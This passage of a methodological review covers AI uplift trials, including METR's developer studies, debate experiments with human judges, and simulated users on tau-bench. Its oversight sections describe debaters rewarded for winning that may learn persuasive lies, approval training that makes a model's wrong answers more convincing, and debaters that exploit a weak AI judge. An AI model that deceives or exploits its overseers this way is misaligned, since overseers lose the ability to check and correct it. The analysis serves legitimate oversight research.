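Even control participants who try to avoid AI may encounter it, since search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. The researcher must decide whether to compare against a world without AI or against what people ordinarily use, and then describe that comparison exactly. One practitioner called gradual change in the comparison a "boiling frog" problem. If each of five successive models is 3 points better than the one before, trials that can detect only differences of at least 10 points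 will probably miss all five improvements, even though the last model is 15 points better than the starting point.

### Models that change during the study

Another practitioner described planning a cybersecurity study around publicly available models that could run code and install tools. Later, a model offered under the same name refused more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If this happened during a three-month study, the researcher might never learn that early and late participants had received different treatments.

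How much a mid-trial update damages the results depends on who gets which version. Suppose a model adds 5 points before an update and 15 after it. If people join both conditions evenly throughout and half of them take part after the update, the trial will correctly estimate an average effect of 10 points. That is the effect of using a changing product over those months, but neither version has a 10-point effect. If the provider gives the update to some users earlier than others, people in the same condition get different treatments at the same time, and the researcher may not know who got which version.

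The best remedy is for the provider to guarantee that the system, including its safety filters, won't change during the study. If the provider won't agree, the researcher can assign people in small blocks over time, so that each week includes both conditions, and send the model a fixed set of test questions every day to detect changes. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state the exact model version and which safeguards were active. They wrote the standard for benchmarks, but readers of a human trial need the same information.

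Even a sound trial of a frozen model may describe a product that nobody uses by the time the results appear.

### METR's developer trials

Two trials by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show how quickly a sound design can stop working. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

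Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that AI would save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. They knew when they were allowed to use AI, but since they expected it to speed them up, a wish to confirm their expectations is unlikely to explain the slowdown. Their mistaken estimates are also a reason not to measure productivity by asking people.

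METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its results:

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning | Late 2025, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
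| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the later trial include zero, but selection was a larger problem. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

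A hypothetical example shows the likely direction of the bias. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 50 of them and 40% on the other 50, an average of 22.5%. If the developer withholds from the trial 40 of the tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining 60 is about 11%. Randomising those 60 tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the saving on them, but it can't correct for the absence of the other 40.

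Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that turn out to be hardest, the remaining tasks done without AI look quick, and AI looks less useful. The time measurements were also unreliable because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR (2026) concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up and only very weak evidence of its size. The pay cut probably made the selection worse.

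### Two reanalyses

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this bias in the released data. The analysis fits a model of this form:

log(time taken) = α + β × log(predicted time without AI) + γ × (AI allowed) + error

The percentage change in time is e^γ − 1, so γ = 0.174 would mean 19% longer. The estimated time saving was 6% across all developers, 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for other tasks. AI therefore does seem to help more with tasks on which developers expected larger savings, which fits METR's explanation.

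TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest savings, which gave a speed-up of about 20%. This shows how much selection could matter, but it isn't a good estimate of the real speed-up. METR reported the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. TFD also chose the one-hour cut-off after seeing that it produced larger differences, deliberately leaned towards high values, and reported no uncertainty.

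*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the earlier trial by considering what would happen if other researchers ran similar trials. Their results would vary by more than chance because they would recruit different people and choose different projects. If this variation resembles that between trials in medicine or economics, the probability that AI slowed developers on average was between 71% and 79%.

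A rough calculation shows where this comes from. The 19% slowdown is 0.174 on the log scale, with a standard error of about 0.08, which on its own gives about a 99% probability of a slowdown. If the true effect also varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total uncertainty is √(0.08² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.26, and the probability falls to about 75%. A single trial can't be used to estimate the 0.25, so the 75% figure depends on whether trials of medicines and economic policies are a good guide to trials of programming tools. The reanalysis doesn't cast doubt on what happened to those 16 developers.

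### Replacing the original design

METR considered six alternatives, including a shorter, more intensive trial with better pay, which might persuade people to accept working without AI. Another was to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and differences between developers would reduce precision.

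Giving everyone the same task solves the problem of withheld tasks, and METR has piloted this. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 8/4.4 ≈ 1.8.

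Nobody had to work without AI, so the design also avoids the refusals that spoiled the previous trial. But the result is a policy effect and doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The result also comes from a single task, so even thousands of participants couldn't show whether the speed-up would be similar on other tasks.

METR's other options were automated tests of AI agents, questionnaires and observational data. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the increase, and one good reason is that developers in the first trial had mistaken beliefs.

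Even accurate answers could mean different things, because people take on different work when they have AI. METR distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in value. Suppose a programmer spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on prototypes, and AI makes prototypes ten times faster but nothing else. The old week's work now takes 36.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.1 times. If the programmer then spends 20 hours a week on prototypes, the new week's work would have taken 220 hours without AI, a speed-up of 5.5 times. The gain in value is probably between the two, since the programmer didn't think most of those prototypes were worth making before.

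Observational data can capture effects that a trial of individual tasks would miss. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared changes at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but output rose less, partly because agents' code created a bottleneck in review. But firms choose when to adopt, and early adopters may already have been changing in different ways from the rest. One of the practitioners suggested that companies introducing a tool in stages should work with researchers, since they can't give it to everyone at once anyway. If the companies chose the order at random, the people still waiting would serve as a control group with little extra effort.

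Some questions have no available control group. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the result as a doubling of the previous pace, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

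### Testing a hypothesis or describing behaviour

The 33 guidelines justify their 0.005 threshold for new causal claims by arguing that early false positives would mislead a young field. They allow a looser threshold for replications and very large preregistered studies, and recommend describing evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of as significant or not.

This standard requires larger samples. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 200 people at the 0.05 threshold and about 330 at 0.005. A study of 110 people, the median sample size among the studies the practitioners discussed, would have only a 24% chance of detecting that effect at the 0.005 threshold.

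Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, take nearly the opposite view. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, they gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a routine three-day procedure. Five had internet access, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group finished. The researchers concluded that people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in such studies, which should aim to describe in detail how people use the system.

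An exact test of the difference between one in five and three in five gives a p-value of 0.52, and a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −16 to +73 percentage points. No result from ten people could have met the guidelines' standard, because even if all five people with AI had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the p-value would have been 0.008.

The observations were still useful. In preliminary sessions, an AI that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. One such case is enough to show that the problem exists and suggests what a larger study should count. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one. Researchers can then see where the AI helps and get several measurements per person instead of a single pass or fail.

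Their argument against hypothesis tests is less convincing. Variation between people is a reason to randomise and recruit more participants, and a description of five people can't show whether they succeeded because of the AI. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Observers who know which participants have the AI can have expectations too, so description also needs safeguards. The researchers suggest having several people record their observations independently.

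The guidelines' threshold has a different weakness in safety research. It guards against reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but when the question is whether a model gives dangerous help, missing a real effect may be worse. A p-value of 0.52 from ten people is not evidence that a system is safe, and neither is a p-value of 0.02 in a study with a threshold of 0.005. The confidence interval is more useful for deciding about risk than whether the result passed the threshold. If the interval includes an effect large enough to matter, the study hasn't ruled that effect out, and the developer needs either more participants or precautions that assume the effect is real.

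## Judges in experiments on AI oversight

Missing a danger can also be the worse mistake in a study of AI oversight. Suppose a developer plans to train AI debaters on the verdicts of human judges. The judges are part of the training method, so if a study wrongly reports that honest debaters win, the developer may end up training systems to deceive people.

### Debaters who play to win

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell asked whether the winning strategy in a debate is honest. The word "winning" matters for the following reasons:

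1. Training rewards a debater for winning, by whatever means.
2. With enough training, debaters will use the strategies that win most often with the judge they face.
3. An experiment shows how well judges do only against the strategies that its own debaters used.
4. High accuracy in an experiment may therefore mean that lying loses, or only that nobody in the study found a good lie.

Let A(h, d) be how often judges pick the right answer when the honest debater uses strategy h and the dishonest one uses strategy d. The honest debater tries to raise A and the dishonest one tries to lower it, so the estimand is:

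max over h of [ min over d of A(h, d) ]

This is the accuracy that the honest debater can guarantee against the best possible lies. Suppose practice changes the judges' accuracy as follows:

| | Unpractised liar | Practised liar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpractised honest debater | 85% | 45% |
| Practised honest debater | 92% | 70% |

A study with beginners on both sides would report 85% accuracy, but training both sides would reduce it to 70%. Practice might instead help the honest side more. If accuracy after training were 90%, the study with beginners would be too pessimistic. Researchers can't tell which is the case by watching beginners.

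Irving and Askell suggested letting debaters practise against each other and keeping those who win most often. Practice makes people better at lying, but they can practise far less than an AI can, and some may remain reluctant to lie. Even the best of the people recruited may be much worse than the best possible debater. Researchers may also keep the wrong people if some debaters win mainly because they argue well for the truth, so they should rank debaters by how they do when arguing for the wrong answer.

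Researchers using AI debaters can use best-of-16 sampling, in which one model writes 16 versions of an argument and a second model picks the most persuasive. This can find strategies that are fairly common in the first model's output. If only one argument in 1,000 would fool the judge, a set of 16 will include such an argument just 1.6% of the time, whereas training could make the debater use such arguments routinely. The second model's picks may also differ from what people find most persuasive.

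Experimenters can show that a debate format fails by finding a lie that reliably wins, but they can't show that no such lie exists just by failing to find one. Testing debaters of increasing skill gives somewhat better evidence that a format works. If judges become more accurate as debaters improve, they are more likely to remain accurate with debaters stronger than any tested, though the trend could reverse.

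### Choosing the question

Irving and Askell also listed nine criteria for a good debate task, and illustrated them with an informal game. Two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge can't. One debater argues for the truth and the other lies. They can draw rectangles on the image to show where they claim an ear or a tail is, and at the end each can reveal one pixel.

Three criteria concern what each person knows. The experimenter must know the true answer to score the judge, the false answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The image game meets all three.

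Another three requirements concern the argument itself. A complete proof must be too long to fit in the debate, or one debater could write it out. The judge must be able to check some facts, which rules out debates about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. The debaters should have no "tells", meaning signs of lying that an AI wouldn't show.

The image game meets the first two of these. A complete argument would describe a huge number of pixels, but the honest debater can narrow the dispute to smaller and smaller parts of the picture until the debaters disagree about one pixel. If each exchange halves the disputed area, 16 exchanges are enough for an image of 65,536 pixels. The honest debater usually wins, but the result is hard to trust because the judge can use time pressure to expose the liar. If the judge gives each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, a human liar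 will struggle to invent them quickly enough.

The experiment also needs enough questions, judges and debaters for reliable statistics. The task should ideally be realistic, and it may target a known human bias. Photographs are plentiful, but the game that uses them is unrealistic. Debates between experts are more realistic, but experts are scarce and may have little practice at misleading people.

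The failed debate about theoretical computer science, described in the first section, shows that avoiding tells can cause other problems. The researchers minimized the layperson's part so that they could hide tells by showing other judges a finished transcript. This let the layperson's misunderstanding go unnoticed. In the second debate, one judge asked questions throughout and other judges read the transcript afterwards. This hides the tells from the later judges, but it clears up their confusion only if the first judge was confused about the same things.

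### A threshold of ability

The threshold hypothesis, that debate helps good judges and harms bad ones, comes from the idea that debate amplifies the judge's existing ability. In a simple model, a judge assesses 11 exchanges independently and sides with the debater they think won more of them. A judge with a 60% chance of assessing each exchange correctly picks the right debater 75% of the time, while a judge with a 40% chance does so 25% of the time. With 101 exchanges, these figures become about 98% and 2%.

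Real exchanges aren't independent, because a debater can keep returning to an argument that fools the judge. Irving and Askell also warned that the threshold could differ from question to question. If a judge evaluates 60% of exchanges correctly on half the questions and 40% on the rest, average accuracy in this model stays at 50% however long the debates are. Researchers who reported only the average would conclude that debate makes no difference.

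Ability may also matter less than how the judge uses the arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI judges decided whether proposed answers to programming and logic problems were correct. An AI critic could agree or disagree with each answer. Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and human judges may behave differently. But before paying for a large human study, researchers could run a small pilot to measure whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks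 the critic's claims.

### Two studies with science fiction stories

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with longer debates and practised debaters. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to a university debating team. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the debaters had read. Debaters could quote short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

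The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser argued for the correct answer in half of the consultancies. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

That calculation treats the sessions as independent. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they weren't, because participants judged repeatedly and some questions shared a story. They also ran checks with partial controls. A standard error just 10% larger would raise the p-value to about 0.06. Six of the participants were members of the research team, so their expectations may also have affected the result.

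Judges learned the right answer after every session because the researchers wanted them to become as good as possible. But debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, so participants had more experience by the time they did consultancies. Their practice at judging would have made consultancy look better, but their practice at deceiving would have had the opposite effect.

The study also tested GPT-4 as debater and consultant, which showed why unpractised liars are a problem. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer in a consultancy, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Supporters of debate hope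 for this pattern as debaters improve, but the evidence is weak because the two changes differ by 12 points, with a standard error of about 8 even if the sessions were independent.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions but had GPT-4-Turbo make all the arguments, with best-of-16 sampling. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Letting judges ask questions during a debate did not change their accuracy. This contrasts with the computer science debates, though a question about a story may leave less room for misunderstanding.

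The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21 for the final test. They selected judges for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, not for how often they were right, because real overseers won't have an answer key. After the initial training, judges received no feedback, which limited learning during the test. Each judge had 47 questions, each about a different story.

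The resulting 953 verdicts came from only 21 people and 47 questions, so both samples limit the precision. If the benefit of debate varies with a standard deviation of 10 points between judges and 10 points between questions, sampling them contributes a standard error of √(10²/21 + 10²/47) ≈ 2.6 points. That is small enough for a 10-point advantage to be convincing. The result applies to trained and selected judges, but developers could also train and select theirs.

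Khan and colleagues also compared 20 versions of AI debaters. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. Testing a range of skill gives better evidence about strong debaters than testing a single level, but the judges in these comparisons were AI models. The debaters had also received training that tends to make models honest, so they may have been bad at lying for the same reason as GPT-4. Weak arguments from the honest debater were the most common cause of human judges' mistakes.

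### Judges who already have an opinion

Nobody has strong opinions about the plot of an obscure story, but overseers may have them about real issues. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether factual claims were true before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage they judged correctly:

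| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, while sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate. Only the first difference was significant. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate, so the results don't show that it works better for people with mainstream views. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy and raised that of the sceptics. The difference between the two advantages is uncertain, at about 10 points with a standard error of at least 6.

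Debate also improved judges' calibration, the match between how confident they are and how often they are right. The Brier score measures both calibration and accuracy by averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

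The study used 121 claims and collected 448 consultancies and 448 debates. Participants judged several claims each, so they could learn from one session to the next. The researchers used mixed-effects models to examine the role of prior beliefs. Participants completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, which implies that only about 51 of the 68 people contributed debates. If they were more careful than the rest, the results would exaggerate the benefit of debate, although accuracy before the sessions was similar for both formats.

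### When agreeing with the AI is enough

People have good reason to trust most AI assistants, unlike a consultant who is wrong half of the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this more realistic case. The researchers showed participants a model's own answers, which were right 75% of the time, and told them that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

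In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. All could question GPT-3.5, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but reading them had no significant benefit overall. In a comparison the researchers hadn't planned, reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong.

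In the second study, 106 people each spent several weeks on 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, and half also got its suggestions about what to look up. The people who got suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

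The model was right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored 75% by always agreeing with it. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether they were overseeing it. A judge who always agrees catches no mistakes, but one who rejects half of the wrong answers and a sixth of the right ones gets the same score (0.25 × 1/2 + 0.75 × 5/6 = 75%). A study of this kind should report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

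Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people helped by a model did better than either people or the model alone. They suggest that participants succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy stops working once the model knows everything its overseer knows. As evidence, they report that participants did worse on exam questions when they had longer conversations with the model. But harder questions may lead to longer conversations, so this comparison has the same problem as the earlier comparisons by chat length.

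Both studies were preregistered and accounted for each person answering several questions. The first drew its questions from a pool of 192 and used statistical models with effects for people and questions. Some of these models failed to fit, and the study also reported simpler ones. The second gave each person a single overall score for the main test and randomised the order of the questions, which kept practice and fatigue from favouring particular ones. In a further model, accuracy varied much more between questions than between people, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 in log-odds. The variance between questions was almost nine times larger, so a follow-up study would need many questions as well as many people.

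### One debate per judge

Carro and colleagues avoided both repeated judgements and carryover by giving each of their 507 participants only one debate or consultancy. Of these participants, 92 read a debate and then answered the question that it was about, while 80 questioned a consultant. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of judges:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
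| Right before | 38 of 92 | 41 of 80 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Right after | 53 of 92 | 39 of 80 |

After a debate, people corrected 19 mistakes and introduced 4. The p-value of 0.028 mentioned in the first section is adjusted for the study's many comparisons. Without that adjustment, it would be about 0.003.

The debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing after the debates would also have raised it on average. But guessing would have made about 19 of the 38 people who were right at first switch to the wrong answer, and only four did. The debates therefore seem to have helped, although the 95% interval for the final accuracy of 58% is about 47% to 68%, which includes 50%.

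A rough calculation from the table puts the improvement with debate about 19 points above the change with consultancy (95% interval 2 to 36). The format may not be the only reason, because judges read finished debates but questioned the consultant live, and average pay was £16.93 an hour for debates and £11.48 for consultancies. The researchers also excluded people who failed an attention check after the session, which could have removed different kinds of people from each group if one format was more tiring. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57% to 73% without improving accuracy, which fits the poor calibration that Rahman and colleagues found.

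The questions came from 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. About nine debate judges shared each topic, but the main test treated them as independent, so the result is less certain for other topics than for these ten.

In another condition, small groups discussed a debate before giving a final verdict. People in the same chat room influence one another, so the researchers added up the changes within each room and tested the room totals instead of individuals. Discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. When the researchers grouped separate judges into threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it.

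The debaters weren't trained to win, and the researchers didn't select the most persuasive arguments. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but not good evidence about what happens when debaters play to win.

### Training on human approval

None of these experiments used the judges' verdicts to train an AI. Such training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people checking them, as it did in the 2024 study by Wen and colleagues.

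Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, both before and after training. People accept 80% of its right answers throughout, but training raises the share of wrong answers they accept from 40% to 60%. Approval then changes as follows:

before: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

after: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%

A developer who measured only approval would think the model had improved. Researchers need to measure, before and after training, how often the model is right and how often people accept its wrong answers. New judges who don't know which version they are checking would keep practice and expectations from affecting the comparison.

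Khan and colleagues found a similar effect without training the consultants. As the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, the consultants became relatively better at defending wrong answers, and the AI judge became less accurate. Adding an opponent might prevent this, since the opponent has a reason to point out the consultant's errors.

Later work on training debaters has had mixed results. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite work by Kenton and colleagues from the same year, in which debate training reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. AI judges are cheap enough to provide the many verdicts that training needs, but they may have different weaknesses from people, so researchers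 would still have to test the trained debaters on human judges.

### How well could the judge have done?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that judges' wrong answers can be evidence of bias only if the study gave them enough information to work out the best decision. Judges should be compared with an ideal judge who has the same information and uses it perfectly, not with someone who knows the answer.

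Suppose a consultant has the right answer half of the time. The consultant's argument sounds convincing in 90% of the cases when it is right and in 60% of the cases when it is wrong. The ideal judge accepts convincing arguments and rejects the rest, which gives an accuracy of:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

A person who scores 60% has therefore lost only 5 of the 40 missing points through poor judgement. Nobody with the same information could have earned the other 35.

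Suppose nobody tells the judge how often the consultant is right, and the judge assumes 90%, which might be reasonable for a good chatbot. Even an unconvincing argument is then more likely to be right than wrong, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 is larger than 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. This judge should always agree with the consultant, and will score 50% in the experiment. The judge will look biased towards machines, but has reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption. The researcher could have prevented this by adding a sentence to the instructions that gives the true rate.

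Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition. Recchia and colleagues used the phrase "most of the time", which also gives participants too little information, since one might take it to mean 60% and another 95%. This vagueness is realistic, because overseers rarely know exactly how reliable a system is, but it makes excessive trust hard to distinguish from a reasonable guess.

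The way researchers score judges also affects what counts as a good decision. Hullman and colleagues recommend using the same rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers, or asking for probabilities under a rule that rewards honest reporting. Michael and colleagues used a rule of the second kind:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the session. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates with human debaters and −1.24 in consultancies with human consultants. They were right in 74% of those consultancies, but would have scored better by saying 50% and stopping at the start. The main reason is the penalty for continuing, which took up to about 0.2 points off their score in an average consultancy of four rounds. Confident mistakes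 also lower the score heavily, and a judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer loses more than 6 points.

Once participants have the necessary information, researchers can look for the source of their mistakes. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources: participants can start from wrong assumptions, misread the evidence, give it the wrong weight, or choose badly despite having the right beliefs. The last kind of mistake can be a simple slip. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, there were 72 cases in which people gave the right answer after the model gave a wrong one, but in four of these they seem to have entered the opposite of what they intended.

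For debates, the ideal judge's score is hard to calculate because nobody knows how often each argument appears in support of a true or false answer. Michael and colleagues estimated that a judge who had read the whole story could score about 92.5%. An ideal judge who sees only the transcript might score lower, because the debaters may leave out important evidence. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. Even an ideal judge might have got some of those debates wrong, and training the honest debaters would probably have helped more than training the judges.

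## Simulated users in place of people

Repeating a study with people for each new system is slow and expensive, so developers often test with simulated users, which are language models prompted or trained to play the person's part. A simulated user can hold thousands of conversations overnight, and a researcher can rerun a scenario with one detail changed. Each conversation can begin with a fresh copy, which avoids carryover and fatigue. Researchers can also test whether a system gives dangerous advice without putting a participant at risk.

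### Three standards

A simulated user can sound like a person, it can produce the same success rates as people, or it can rank systems in the same order as people. Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Take the hypothetical systems A and B from the first section, where B asks for missing details and A doesn't:

| Success rate | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
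| Real people | 66% | 75% |
| Simulated users who never leave out a detail | 90% | 80% |
| Simulated users who leave out details as often as people but make fewer other mistakes | 76% | 85% |

Simulated users that never leave out a detail reproduce the exam scores and rank the worse system higher. Those that leave out some details overestimate both systems by 10 points but still rank the better one higher. Their results are good enough for a developer choosing between A and B, but not for a health service that needs to know how well its patients will do.

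Sounding human is the easiest standard to test, but the result can depend on whether people or software judge the simulated user. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on about 88,000 technical-support chats from a telecoms company. Sixteen volunteers from the company compared pairs of conversations for realism, and over 333 votes they rated the best model almost as realistic as real customers. But a classifier trained to tell real conversations from that model's was right 97.7% of the time. Each conversation may be plausible even if the collection has too many of one kind and too few of another. The same model had written the support agent's side, which may have helped the classifier. When the model wrote only single customer messages within real conversations, the classifier's accuracy fell to 77.9%.

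Veyret and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini grade the customers' coherence, and real customers got lower marks than most of the simulated ones. An AI grader may therefore give simulated users higher marks for being tidier than people.

Prompting a general-purpose model to behave like a user often produces long, polite messages. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, the default simulated user averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Asking for terse messages and supplying real examples changed averages like this one, but a classifier could still separate simulated sessions from real ones. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared 998 real messages with a model's reconstructions of them. The reconstructions were rated less similar to real users on every dimension, and the largest gap was in how gradually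 they gave out information. That gap matters most for testing, because a simulated user that gives every detail at the start doesn't test whether the system can ask for missing information.

### *Lost in Simulation* and its two sets of tasks

Two studies in 2026 compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. A language model normally plays the customer, who might want to return an air purifier. The agent looks up and changes orders, and software then checks whether the shop's database is in the correct state.

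Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the model that played the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The rates with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking as the customer fell in between. Some of the 9-point range is noise, since the rates for a single customer model had a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points across three runs. Even so, a developer who updated the simulated customer along with the agent could mistake a change in the customer for an improvement in the agent.

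With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time on a subset of 18 tasks. On the same tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, it succeeded 50.0% of the time, a gap of about 5 points. The rates above are 22 to 31 points higher than the rate with participants, but they cover more tasks, so that difference doesn't show how much simulation exaggerates success.

Even the 50.0% partly reflects the design. The researchers ran every task five times with simulated users, then picked three tasks at each success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Those six rates average 50%.

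Their main measure was therefore not the overall gap but an adaptation of expected calibration error (ECE), which compares the rates level by level:

ECE = sum over levels of wᵢ × |success with people − success with simulated users|

Here wᵢ is the share of human sessions at level i. For US participants the error was 15.1 points, about three times the overall gap, because it sums absolute values and so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel as they do in an average. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on tasks at the 60% level, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

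Sorting tasks by five runs probably inflates this error. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs and landing in the 0% level. Five new runs with the same simulated user would therefore tend to show more success at the bottom level and less at the top, even with no people involved. When the researchers told the simulated user to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks again, 11 changed level. The new prompt may have caused some of those changes, and chance may have caused the rest.

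The error was 11.7 points for white participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's, a difference that remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Even with perfect simulated users, chance would produce an error of about 4 or 5 points for a group of 40 people doing four tasks each, because absolute values can't cancel out. But both dialect groups were larger than that and fairly similar in size, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between their errors.

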